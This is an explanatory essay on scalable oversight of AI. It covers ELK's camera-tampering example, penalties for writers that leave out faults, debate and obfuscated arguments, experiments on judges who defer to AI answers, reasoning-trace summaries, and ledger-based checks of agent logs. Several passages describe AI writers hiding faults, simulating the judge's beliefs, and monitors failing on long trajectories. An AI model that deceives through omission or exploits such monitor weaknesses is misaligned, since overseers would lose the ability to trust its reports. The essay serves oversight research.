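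A list of required topics helps only if it is complete. One participant in *bayesian persuasion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong about applying the economic model to AI, expects that defining all possible states of the world will be practically impossible in most cases. A judge can avoid having to define them all by asking only whether a solution is safe, but then has to decide what "safe" includes.

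Silence is also less informative when the writer might not know whether a program is faulty. Suppose the writer checks only half of the 100 deletion programs from the earlier example, 10 of which delete undated records. It shows the judge the 45 good results, hides the 5 bad ones and has no results for the other 50 programs. A program without a result is still 82% likely to be sound, because 45 of those 55 are. A judge who needs 50% confidence therefore approves all 100 programs, including the 10 faulty ones, while a judge who needs 95% rejects all 55, including the 45 sound ones. With a reliable record of which checks the writer ran, the judge could identify the 5 faulty programs whose results the writer hid.

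### Trained to say what the judge would believe

A writer trained on approval can become misleading even if nobody chose a misleading rule. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with the SmartVault, an imaginary building where an AI system protects a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be in place after a thief has taken it.

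To predict that video correctly, the system has to take the tampering into account, so in some sense it "knows" about it. The researchers therefore want to add a reporter, a part of the model that uses the same internal information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to know the right answer, and at least two kinds of reporter would answer all of those correctly. A direct translator puts the system's internal information into human terms. A human simulator answers with what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. When the camera has been hacked in a way that people can't detect, the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

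The same could happen with summaries. If the program had 50 lines, the judge would spot the one that changes blank dates to 1900, so both kinds of writer would learn to mention it. The judge would miss that line among 5,000, and a writer that simulates the judge would then call the program safe. Its summary might save the judge time, but it would contain no information about safety that the judge couldn't have worked out from the same evidence.

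Mistakes in the training data make the problem worse because they lead training to favour a writer that simulates the judge over an honest one. If the judge mislabels 20 of 1,000 training programs, an honest writer disagrees with 20 of the labels, while a perfect simulator agrees with them all.

This argument shows that approval training can fail, but not how often it will. Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible case in which a training method fails. They say it isn't obvious which reporter would result from training, and they find it plausible at first sight that direct translation is the most natural way for a model to answer. Even a direct translator can report only information the system has.

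The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward reporters for being sensitive to what is really happening. If two situations produce the same video, but the diamond is in place in one and the camera has been hacked in the other, a human simulator has to give the same answers in both. A company could similarly give a writer the faulty deletion program and a corrected version that the judge can't distinguish from it, and reward the writer for summarising them differently. But the summaries might differ in a detail unrelated to the fault, so someone who knows about the fault would still have to check that the summaries describe it.

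### What a spot check has to cost the writer

A company can also try to make omissions unprofitable. Suppose the judge reads 100 random lines of the 5,000, which gives a 4% chance of reaching the faulty pair. Let G be the writer's gain from an approval, c the chance that the judge catches an omission, and F the penalty if that happens. A writer who reports the fault gets no approval and gains nothing. Leaving it out is a losing bet only if

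$$(1-c)G - cF < 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad F > \frac{1-c}{c}\,G$$

With c = 0.04, the penalty must exceed 24 times the gain from approval. If the judge recognises the fault only half the time when it reads the faulty lines, c falls to 0.02 and the penalty must exceed 49 times the gain.

These figures apply to a writer who is certain there is a fault. A writer who thinks there is a 10% chance of a fault faces only a 0.4% chance of being caught if it keeps quiet, so it would mention its suspicion only if the penalty were more than 249 times the gain.

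The company can reduce the penalty it needs by rewarding honest warnings. If an honest warning brought the writer half as much as an approval, a penalty of more than 11.5 times the gain from approval would be enough when the writer is certain. Researchers have also trained models to report their own violations.

A developer can set a penalty of any size in training, but the writer will still get away with 24 of every 25 omissions. If the company has only a few large solutions to judge, it may never catch an omission. A writer may also learn to leave out only the faults the judge doesn't recognise. A penalty of any size does nothing about the faults an honest writer misses, except perhaps to make it search harder or add warnings about everything.

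### A second model that looks for omissions

Random reading is inefficient because the judge doesn't know where to look. A second model, rewarded for exposing omissions, can search the whole solution and point the judge to a single line. This is the idea behind debate, which Geoffrey Irving and two co-authors proposed in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

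*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The reviewing model claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The coding model defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewing model disputes one step, a call to a software library, and the coding model cites the library's documentation. The reviewing model replies that the company's live system runs a different version of the library. A person can check the version number quickly without understanding the rest of the change.

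Debate can also deal with summaries that are accurate but misleading. *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's report on debates between people in front of human judges, found that a dishonest debater could make only correct claims and still leave a false impression. They added a question to each round about which side's answer the claims supported, so that the honest debater could attack the false impression directly. The summary "Deletes records older than seven years" would be open to that attack. They also let the opponent question a saved copy of a debater who had made an ambiguous statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debaters went on to examine, so it can't adjust the statement's meaning to suit that part.

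They had no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. In such an argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can find the faulty step. One example uses RSA-2048, a number with more than 600 digits that is known not to be prime. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to say which, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time.

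The judge can't reject every argument that the opponent calls suspicious, because a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound one. Checking a few steps doesn't help much either, because all the steps of the honest argument and almost all the steps of the obfuscated one turn out to be correct. Barnes and Christiano consider the RSA example too easy to recognise, but they could construct less obvious cases for all the physics questions they studied. Honest arguments were also long. One had about 30 steps with less than half of it written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

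### The reply in prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the critic doesn't have to find the faulty step. One model, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim and labels its probability too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim, and a person judges only the last one. The prover's reward grows with the error in the estimate, but only if the label is correct.

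Suppose the prover offers ten claims, one of which is false, and neither model can identify it. The estimator gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true claim, for which the estimate is off by ten percentage points. If it repeats the process with that claim, the next error is at most about one point. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding a flaw that it can't find itself.

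The researchers prove that an estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using computing power comparable to the prover's. An honest prover can win too, but only with an argument that doesn't depend too delicately on any of its parts. They call an argument ρ-stable if an error of at most ε in the probability of each claim changes the overall verdict with probability at most ρε. For instance, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find this has ρ = 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it.

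Safety properties tend to do badly on this measure. "The program never deletes a newer record" holds only if every part of the program behaves correctly, and an argument from ten claims that must all be true has ρ = 10. If the estimator gives each claim a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten hold can be as low as 50%. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. With four rounds and ten claims in each, that is on the order of 256 debates for ρ = 4 and 10,000 for ρ = 10. The whole argument also contains 10,000 smallest claims, so at ρ = 10 the protocol would be no more efficient than picking claims at random. The claim that a program has a backup step is easier to defend with a stable argument because it can rest on evidence from many separate lines.

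Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest proving precise claims by machine and using debate for the rest. For code, they would have the prover supply many tests, so that the case for the code doesn't depend on any single test. This would catch common faults more reliably than a fault that appears in one record in 1,000.

Their proof also relies on training to find a suitable estimator. It shows that one exists, but the procedure that constructs it needs the right answers at every step, so it can't be used on questions whose answers are unknown. The guarantee applies to the average over many questions, not to each verdict. The researchers corrected an error in the main theorem's definition of stability in the July 2026 version.

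*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) examines what else a company would need before relying on debate to keep an AI research agent honest. The people who judge the final claims must be right often enough. The company also needs evidence that the models aren't holding back good arguments, such as a critic deliberately hiding a flaw. The researchers don't yet know how to get robust evidence of this, and they say nobody can currently make a strong case from their sketch. The sketch is also meant for settings where a few mistakes do little damage, so a program that can destroy customers' records in a single run would need other protection.

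## Experiments with judges who read a summary instead of the source

### Whole books judged piece by piece

Three years after Leike and colleagues proposed supervising work from summaries, OpenAI made an early, large-scale attempt at it. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels, averaging more than 100,000 words. GPT-3 could read only about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, so the researchers arranged the work as a tree. A simple program cut each book into passages, and the model summarised each one. The program then joined the summaries of roughly ten to thirteen passages into a new text for the model to summarise, and the process repeated until there was one summary of the whole book. Each step shortened the text by a factor of five to ten.

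People supervised the training one step at a time. They wrote example summaries or chose the better of two of the model's, and they compared a summary only with the text the model had just read. That text was a passage from the book at the bottom of the tree and the model's own earlier summaries higher up. Otherwise, a person would have had to read the whole book to give feedback on its summary, which the researchers estimate would have cost over 50 times as much.

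For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 that the model had not been trained on. They wrote their own summaries and rated the model's on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, and just over 15% got a 5. Some human-written summaries scored no higher, but the human-written ones were much better on average.

The model's summaries of whole books also scored lower than its summaries at any single step, because mistakes accumulate from step to step. If a fact has an 80% chance of being kept at each step, it has only a 41% chance of remaining after four. The people who judge the higher steps can't notice the loss, because the fact is already missing from the text they compare the summary with. Judged against that text, a summary that accurately repeats a false statement from a lower summary deserves full marks.

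Some mistakes came from reading a passage without its context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model reported a request for "her hand in marriage". A summary of the deletion program from the earlier sections could go wrong in the same way, because the fault appears only when the part that cleans up dates is read together with the part that deletes records. A model that summarised each part separately would see a harmless default value in the first and a correct seven-year rule in the second.

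Wu and colleagues describe a related problem with themes that a novelist builds from small hints, such as growing resentment between two characters. Each hint may be too minor for a chapter summary, so the final summary can miss something that readers of the book would notice.

The tree helps with false statements because anyone who doubts a claim in the final summary can trace it to the passage it came from. This doesn't work for omissions, since there is no sentence to trace.

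The researchers also asked a second model questions about books and film scripts, giving it only the summaries to read. On a 100-point measure of overlap with the reference answers, it scored 21.6 at best. The best earlier system, which searched the full texts, scored 32.0, although some others that used the full texts did worse than the model reading summaries. The test probably favoured summaries, since its questions came from Wikipedia's plot summaries and so concerned events that someone had already thought worth summarising. Smaller answering models did much worse with the same summaries.

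### Weak judges and an article they couldn't see

By 2024, researchers were using weak language models in place of human judges. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested four judge models of different strengths on nine tasks, each with 128 two-answer questions. The main adviser was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was at least as capable as any of the judges.

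In three of the tasks, the question was about an article that only the advisers could read. Under consultancy, one adviser argued for an answer and the judge could question the adviser. In a debate, two advisers argued for opposite answers. Advisers could quote the article, and the judge could use a tool to verify that each quotation appeared in it. Their arguments were in effect summaries by biased writers, which the judge read instead of the article. The judge couldn't see what the advisers had left out.

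Judges did best when the researchers gave them the article. Without it, they did better with debate than with consultancy or no help. In tasks that had no article, such as mathematics and logic, judges had the same information as the advisers but less skill. On these tasks, debate helped a little or not at all compared with letting judges answer alone.

Debate's lead over consultancy is less impressive than it sounds because consultancy was a weak baseline, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. They told the consultant to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would have been right only half the time. When they let the consultant choose its side instead, judges were just as likely to believe it when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. Training the consultant on these verdicts would reinforce its mistakes. When a debater chose its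 side, judges were much better at rejecting a wrong choice than they were in consultancy, and slightly worse at accepting a right one.

Later researchers looked for harder comparisons. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained models to debate, whereas Kenton's team had only prompted them. The strongest baseline in Arnesen's study showed the judge an argument for each answer. Sudhir and colleagues (2025) criticised the use of consultancy with assigned sides as a benchmark and proposed measuring how strongly a method rewards an AI system for telling the truth rather than deceiving.

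### Summaries of 48 invented languages

An experiment from July 2026 tested a more cooperative arrangement, in which a strong model tries to teach a weaker one. It was meant to simulate AI research on a small scale, where a company might have 10,000 pieces of research by AI agents and want a short summary that helps a person decide whether the next system is safe.

The experimenters generated 48 languages from grammatical rules found in real languages. Each had a few basic rules that applied to most phrases and some rarer exceptions. A strong model received 100 phrases with English translations, worked out the grammar and wrote a summary within a fixed token limit. A weak model, the student, then used the summary to translate 40 new phrases or to judge whether a proposed translation was correct. Every model also had a glossary, so the summary only needed to explain the grammar.

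In one of the languages, "bidapo kokanotivsino mikikerap" means "rocks hold cup". The object comes first, then the subject, then the verb, and the ending -sino marks a plural. One of the exceptions is that an object takes the prefix donu- if it is an animal.

Three versions of Anthropic's Claude wrote the summaries. From strongest to weakest, they were Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. The main student was Gemma-3-12B, a small model from Google. Gemma translated 43% of the new phrases exactly right with Opus's 150-token summary and 40% with all 100 examples and no summary, a difference within the margin of error. With both, it got 50% right, and adding the summary to the examples improved its score in 39 of the 48 languages.

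Gemma gained nothing from a summary it had written itself or from Opus's summary of a different language. To help, a summary therefore had to describe the language in question and come from a model that had understood it.

### Better than the true rules

Opus's summaries were also more useful to Gemma than the complete rulebooks the experimenters had used to generate the languages. Gemma still did better with the summaries after the experimenters removed from the rulebooks every rule Opus had omitted, so the advantage came from Opus's wording rather than from leaving out rare rules that might have confused Gemma. For example, one rulebook has a rule that "fa" makes a sentence negative and another that "dani" does so when the verb ends in a consonant. Opus combined these into one instruction to use "fa" after a vowel and "dani" after a consonant. This is a gain in usable information, as Xu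 and colleagues define it, because the summary contains no more than the rulebook but Gemma can do more with it.

Models that translated well didn't always write helpful summaries. Given all 100 examples, Sonnet translated 93% of the new phrases correctly, close to Opus's 99%. But Sonnet's best summary helped Gemma only about as much as 15 examples would have, and Haiku's helped less than 10 examples would have. In its summary of the language with "bidapo", Sonnet put the verb in the wrong place and wrote that donu- marks a singular object. A developer can't assume that an AI system's account of its method is correct just because the system succeeds at the task.

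Longer summaries weren't always better. Gemma translated best when the limit was 150 tokens for summaries by Opus, or 200 for those by the other two writers. Its accuracy fell by 4 to 8 percentage points as the limit rose further. The experimenters believe that the longer summaries stated the same rules in more words, which made the rules harder to apply.

Opus could adapt a summary to its reader. When the experimenters told it that the student had a particular false belief about a language, it corrected the belief in 44 of the 48 summaries. When they told it that the student already knew a rule, it left the rule out only twice, although doing so would have made room for other rules.

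### Judging is easier than translating

The students did better as judges. For every new phrase, the experimenters prepared a correct translation and an incorrect one that broke a single grammatical rule, so random guessing would be right half the time. Gemma judged up to 77% of the translations correctly. Longer summaries didn't reduce accuracy in this task, though it levelled off at around 300 tokens. For judging, a summary was more useful to Gemma than either the 100 examples or the rulebook.

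Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker student from Alibaba, translated no better with the summaries than with the glossary alone, and even with all the examples it translated only 19% of phrases correctly. But as a judge, it was right 64% of the time with Opus's summary and 51% without it. Similarly, a person who could never write a large program might be able to use a good summary to recognise a bad program.

The difference between 64% and 77% accuracy could determine whether a judge is worth consulting. Take the earlier example of 100 deletion programs, 10 of them faulty, where approving a faulty program does 20 units of harm and rejecting a sound one does 1. Rejecting every program does 90 units of harm. If a judge is equally accurate on sound and faulty programs, then at 77% it approves 2.3 faulty programs and rejects 20.7 sound ones on average, which does about 67 units of harm. At 64%, the harm is about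 104 units, so the company would do better to reject everything.

### When the evidence is wrong

A body of research will contain errors, so the experimenters also corrupted some examples by giving the phrases a random wrong word order. The summaries contained fewer correct rules as the share of corrupted examples grew. Opus often stopped stating a fixed word order when the evidence conflicted, but Sonnet kept stating one even when half the examples were wrong.

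Opus's caution is the better habit, but it can hide conflicts in the evidence. For the language with "bidapo", Opus wrote that the subject, object and verb could come "in any order", which isn't true, and that the object could be recognised by the prefix donu- instead. It didn't mention that half of the examples disagreed with the rest. A student that only has to translate can manage without this fact, but someone deciding how far to trust a body of research would want to know it more than almost anything else.

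### What the students were judging

Gemma and Qwen read each translation in full and compared it with the rules in the summary. By contrast, a company that reads a summary of a deletion program knows roughly what the program should do but doesn't see the program itself. The experiment therefore supports giving a weak judge a summary of the standard more than a summary of the solution.

Judges also gain more accuracy from knowing common rules than rare ones. When a low limit forced the writers to leave rules out, Opus was best at keeping those that applied to the most phrases. Choosing rules by frequency makes sense for helping a translator, but not for choosing warnings for a safety review. If violations of one rare rule made up 2% of the incorrect translations, a judge who missed them all would lose only one percentage point of accuracy. With only 100 examples, the writer might never have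 seen one that involved such a rule.

The experimenters assumed an honest writer and say the method doesn't help if the writer is scheming against the reader. They asked the models for helpful summaries, and neither Opus nor the other models had an incentive to cause a wrong verdict. The languages in the experiments are also simpler than research, where errors tend to repeat from one paper to the next and a summary may need ideas that its reader doesn't have.

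### Why the two experiments point different ways

Kenton's judges did best with the source, while Gemma did about as well with a summary as with the source and judged translations better with the summary. The most likely reason is that the judges differed in how much they could learn from the source. An article usually states the answer to a reading question directly, so a judge who can read the article doesn't need someone else's version. The 100 translated phrases don't state any rules, and Gemma had trouble inferring them, so a summary from a writer that had already worked them out could help.

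The writers' aims also differed, since half of the consultants were arguing for a false answer, whereas Opus was trying to help. The questions also differed in how much they depended on a single detail. One sentence in a long article may settle a reading question, and an adviser can choose not to quote it. In the invented languages, a few rules covered most of the test phrases, so a short text could prepare the student for nearly all of them.

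Neither experiment varied these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. Kenton's team also didn't test a judge who had both the article and the debate, although having both the source and the summary worked best for Gemma.

A manager who can't read code is in a position like Gemma's. But whether a program ever deletes a newer record is more like one of Kenton's reading questions, since two lines out of 5,000 can settle it. The manager needs a summary most when its writer can most easily mislead by leaving something out.

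### Judges who expect the AI to be right

Human judges usually know that an AI system is right more often than not, and this affects how they read its explanations. Recchia and colleagues tested the effect in two studies, telling participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Its answers were right 75% of the time.

In the first study, 192 people were each asked four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. They answered each question, discussed it with an early OpenAI model, then answered again. Half also read the model's arguments for both answers before the discussion.

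Talking to the model raised the participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting its answer every time. The average probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%. It changed less when the model was wrong than when it was right, so the participants had some ability to tell wrong answers from right ones.

Participants did much worse on the cases that matter most for oversight, those where the model's original answer was wrong. Each participant had exactly one such question, for a total of 192 cases. They got 72 of these right, or 38%, compared with about 82% of the other questions. In 20 of the 72, the model had switched to the correct answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the right answer from what it told them. They therefore overcame a wrong answer through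 their own questioning in about one in five of the 192 cases. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions would do little against a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

Reading arguments for both answers didn't significantly improve overall accuracy, but it did help when the model was wrong. Kenton's team had found the same pattern with model judges. Overall accuracy therefore understates the value of opposing arguments, since a judge who merely agrees with a correct answer adds nothing. Recchia's team hadn't planned this comparison, so the result needs confirmation.

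In the second study, people had more time and access to outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions each. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written to help people test its answer. Experts thought that for every wrong answer, at least one point on the list was likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth, though often fewer than half the points were useful in this way.

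The list didn't help. People who had it answered 73% of the questions correctly and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups again did about as well as if they had accepted every answer. After their research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This suggests that a judge who is told where to look may still believe the original claim after checking it, at least when most of the suggested checks reveal no errors.

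In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. They suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy works only as long as people know things the model doesn't.

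Model judges can defer similarly. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, asked eight models to look for errors in 237 step-by-step solutions to difficult physics problems. Telling the judges the correct final answer made them considerably better overall, but they got better at spotting errors only in solutions that reached a wrong answer. They showed no sign of improvement on the 24 solutions that contained an error but still reached the right answer.

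The researchers then gave seven of the judges a false answer, presented as correct, that matched the solution's own wrong conclusion. The reasoning and its errors stayed the same, but the judges flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. This also affected stronger judges such as Claude Fable 5, which flagged 83% of the faulty solutions when it had no answer to compare them with and 19% when the false answer agreed with them.

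A company that shows its judge the line "all tests passed" before the code might cause the same trouble. Even if the tests did pass, the judge could become less likely to notice how the code handles a blank date. It would be safer to have the judge examine the code and record a verdict before seeing the line. The errors in the physics solutions were ordinary mistakes, so the figures don't show how well these judges would do against deliberate sabotage.

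### Summaries of a model's own reasoning

Many language models now work through a problem in a long text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Some companies show users a summary of the trace instead of the trace itself. This summary could help a judge understand how the model reached its answer.

Sometimes the judge has no summary to read. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human-rights cases, used OpenAI models whose full reasoning traces are hidden. The summary was empty in 50%, 20% or 7% of cases, depending on the prompt setup, although the models had used an average of roughly 1,700 to 3,500 reasoning tokens. The researchers didn't score the summaries because even the non-empty ones might not reflect the hidden reasoning.

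*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that summarising a trace may also remove doubts, dead ends and corrections and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. It doesn't measure how often this happens. In the deletion example, the trace might contain "not sure what to do about blank dates, use 1900 for now". Because the model went on to finish the program, a summary of its successful steps would probably omit this remark, and the judge would lose the best clue to the fault.

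Yeadon and colleagues cite *How much does a reasoning summary reveal?* (Algaba and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which readers predicted whether a model's answer was correct. How much summaries and full traces added varied substantially with the reader's strength and with whether the reader could see the prompt. Yeadon's team points out that readers in such tests may use clues in the prompt, such as how hard the question looks. A reader who predicts failure on every hard question could score well without finding a single mistake in the reasoning.

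*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) found that weaker readers gained more, although it used shortened reasoning traces rather than summaries. Without help, one reader answered 67% of the questions correctly and another about 56%. When they were given parts of another model's reasoning, the second reader improved more and nearly caught up. The reasoning spoiled some of each reader's correct answers, but it corrected more than it spoiled. Qwen's failure to translate suggests that the benefit doesn't keep growing as readers get weaker, since a reader needs some skill to use an explanation at all.

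A summary of a model's reasoning may make little difference to how well people solve problems. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 participants ten logic problems in the style of the American law-school entrance test, along with a model's answers. Participants who also saw a summary of the model's reasoning performed about as well as those who saw only the answers.

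A summary that describes careful work isn't good evidence that the work was careful. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) examined whether eleven features of about 1,760 summaries of GPT-5.5's reasoning were related to the quality of the references the model supplied. One feature was concern about whether references were authentic. Stronger signs of these features didn't consistently go with verifiable references, so a judge who reads a summary that expresses concern about fake references still has to look the references up.

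## Experiments that check rules against a record of an agent's actions

A company may not know what an agent should have avoided until long after the agent has finished. Suppose a company discovers that its AI office assistant, which has handled thousands of requests, once emailed a customer's file to a stranger. The company writes a new rule against emailing anyone the user didn't mention. It then wants to find every stored trajectory, the full log of the agent's messages, tool calls and results, in which the agent broke the rule. It could reread them all, but it would have to do so again each time an incident led to a new rule.

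*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that uses less compute. One model, the writer, reads each trajectory once and produces a ledger, a factual record of what the agent did. The writer never sees a rule and is instructed not to judge the agent's behaviour. A second model, the reader, then checks each new rule against the ledger without seeing the trajectory. The writer therefore can't slant the ledger towards a verdict on a particular rule, but it also has no information about which facts a later rule will depend on.

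### Trajectories and rules

The main experiments used 900 trajectories, 300 from each of three benchmarks. SHADE-Arena gives agents office work such as sending email and booking travel. In half of its 300 trajectories, the agent also completed a hidden side task. The median length was about 28,000 tokens.

The other 600 trajectories are customer-service conversations, with median lengths below 4,000 tokens. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that serve simulated airline and retail customers under written guidelines. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) adds a telecom service whose customers can also use tools, for example to change a setting on their own phones.

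Nagarajan and colleagues wrote four types of rule:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Single action | Do not complete a purchase or reservation (the rule names the tools that count) |
| Single action in plain words | The same rule without tool names, listing flights, hotels, money transfers and so on |
| Combined facts | Do not email anyone whose address is missing from the user's messages |
| Paired versions | Do not make a purchase above a limit, set one cent below the agent's largest purchase in one version and one cent above it in the other |

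The combined rules are needed because checking each step separately can miss a violation. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows in which every step passes its own check but the workflow as a whole breaks a rule. For example, if an agent may spend $100 in total, ten payments of $15 exceed the limit even though no single payment does.

A script determined the right answer for each rule from the results of the agent's tool calls. For the email rule, it compared every recipient, including anyone copied, with the addresses in the user's messages. The labels therefore don't depend on a model's judgment, but the test covers only rules that a script can check. A company could run the same script on those rules and get every answer right. Ledgers would be more useful for rules that are hard to turn into code, but the study has less evidence about these.

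Even the scripts needed correcting. One airline rule prohibited booking a flight through an airport the customer hadn't named, but the original script counted JFK as unnamed when the customer had said "New York". The researchers dropped that rule and another ambiguous one, and corrected the labels for two others without looking at any model's predictions.

### Two ledgers and one measure

The researchers compared two forms of ledger. The structured ledger has seven fixed sections, including a summary of the request, the user's explicit constraints, a list of the actions that changed something and a count of operations. The narrative ledger is a chronological prose account of every action, including its targets, amounts and outcomes. The prompt for the narrative ledger specifies a length of about 1,100 tokens.

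Gemma-4-12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, served as both writer and reader. For each rule, the reader gave a verdict and a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the area under a curve that plots violations caught against false alarms. It is also the chance that a trajectory that breaks the rule gets a higher score than one that doesn't, with ties counting half:

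$$\text{AUC} = \Pr(s_{\text{breaks}} > s_{\text{complies}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_{\text{breaks}} = s_{\text{complies}})$$

A reader that guesses gets 0.5, and one that ranks every violation above every compliant trajectory gets 1. The measure doesn't depend on where the company draws the line between "suspicious" and "fine", which matters because the 12B model's verdicts on full trajectories were almost useless. On the email rule, it flagged 198 of the 207 compliant trajectories, although it gave 160 of those the lowest suspicion score.

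### What the readers found

The table shows the average AUC for each of the eight sets of rules. The researchers tested the paired versions separately.

| Benchmark and rules | Narrative ledger, 12B reader | Full trajectory, 12B reader | Full trajectory, 31B reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, single action | .882 | .881 | .923 |
| SHADE-Arena, plain words | .891 | .836 | .898 |
| SHADE-Arena, combined facts | .777 | .706 | .713 |
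| τ-bench, single action | .938 | .830 | .929 |
| τ-bench, plain words | .920 | .769 | .829 |
| τ-bench, combined facts | .825 | .823 | .905 |
| τ²-bench, single action | .979 | .971 | .992 |
| τ²-bench, plain words | .966 | .816 | .969 |

The 12B model did at least as well with the ledger as with the full trajectory in every set. The improvement was statistically significant in four sets: combined facts on SHADE-Arena, single actions and plain words on τ-bench, and plain words on τ²-bench. In the other four, the difference could be due to chance, but that doesn't prove the two methods are equally good.

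On the combined rules from SHADE-Arena, the small model with the ledger beat a 31B model with the full trajectory. Most of that advantage comes from the rule about unmentioned email recipients, where the small model with the ledger scored .840, the 12B model .591 and the 31B model .630. On the combined rules from τ-bench, which require counting orders and adding up amounts, the 31B model was clearly better.

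The paired versions tested whether the reader applied the rule or just reacted to suspicious behaviour. When a small edit reversed the correct verdict, the ledger reader got both versions right in 88% of pairs. With full trajectories, the 12B model did so in 60% of pairs and the 31B model in 92%. When an edit should have made no difference, the ledger reader got both right in 74% of pairs, and the 12B model with full trajectories did so in 86%.

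A company that acts on the scores has to choose a threshold for flagging trajectories. The researchers chose thresholds on half of the trajectories, aiming to flag at most 10% of compliant ones, and tested them on the other half. On SHADE-Arena's combined rules, the ledger reader caught 60% of violations, the 31B model 45% and the 12B model 6%. The deletion example assumed 10 violations in 100 and a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm. With those figures, and a false alarm counted as one unit of harm, using the ledger reader at these thresholds would cause about 85 units of harm per 100 trajectories and using the 31B model about 113, while flagging every trajectory would cause 90. Lower thresholds might reduce the harm, but at these thresholds the absence of a flag would be weak evidence that an agent had complied.

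### Why a shorter record can work better

Long trajectories are hard for models to judge. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) found in *Paranoid Monitors* that standard monitors gave harmless trajectories higher suspicion scores than harmful ones once the text exceeded 30,000 tokens. According to *Classifier Context Rot*, three frontier models missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often when the actions came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* reports that monitors often do better with less information.

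Length doesn't fully explain the ledger's advantage. The ledger's largest gains came on the short customer-service conversations. On SHADE-Arena's single-action rules, the 12B model did almost as well on the longest third of the full trajectories (.859) as on the shortest third (.870).

A more likely explanation is that the ledger's writer has already picked out the relevant actions. When the 12B model had to list those actions from the full trajectory before deciding, the ledger no longer had a significant lead, excluding answers that ran out of space. The writer may also help by describing tool calls in ordinary words. When the rules stopped naming tools, the 12B model's AUC on full trajectories fell by .045 to .155, depending on the benchmark, while the ledger reader's changed by less than .02. Like the summaries of invented languages, the ledger gives its reader more usable information.

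The language summaries worked best alongside the examples, but adding the full action log to the ledger made results worse. On SHADE-Arena's combined rules, it lowered the AUC from .777 to .691, or to .740 if the log came first. The examples were only 100 short phrases, while these logs averaged about 29,000 tokens, enough to make the ledger easy to overlook.

### When the ledger pays for itself

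Let w be the number of tokens needed to write a ledger, r_ℓ the number needed to check one rule against it, and r_x the number needed to check one rule against the full trajectory. Checking k rules one at a time costs

$$C_{\text{ledger}}(k) = w + k\,r_\ell \qquad\text{and}\qquad C_{\text{reread}}(k) = k\,r_x$$

On SHADE-Arena, writing a narrative ledger took about 31,900 tokens, nearly all of them spent reading the trajectory. A check then took about 2,100 tokens with the ledger and 30,100 without it. The ledger is cheaper when

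$$k > \frac{w}{r_x - r_\ell} = \frac{31{,}900}{30{,}100 - 2{,}100} \approx 1.14$$

| Rules checked | With a ledger | By rereading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 34,000 tokens | about 30,000 tokens |
| 2 | about 36,000 | about 60,000 |
| 8 | about 49,000 | about 240,000 |

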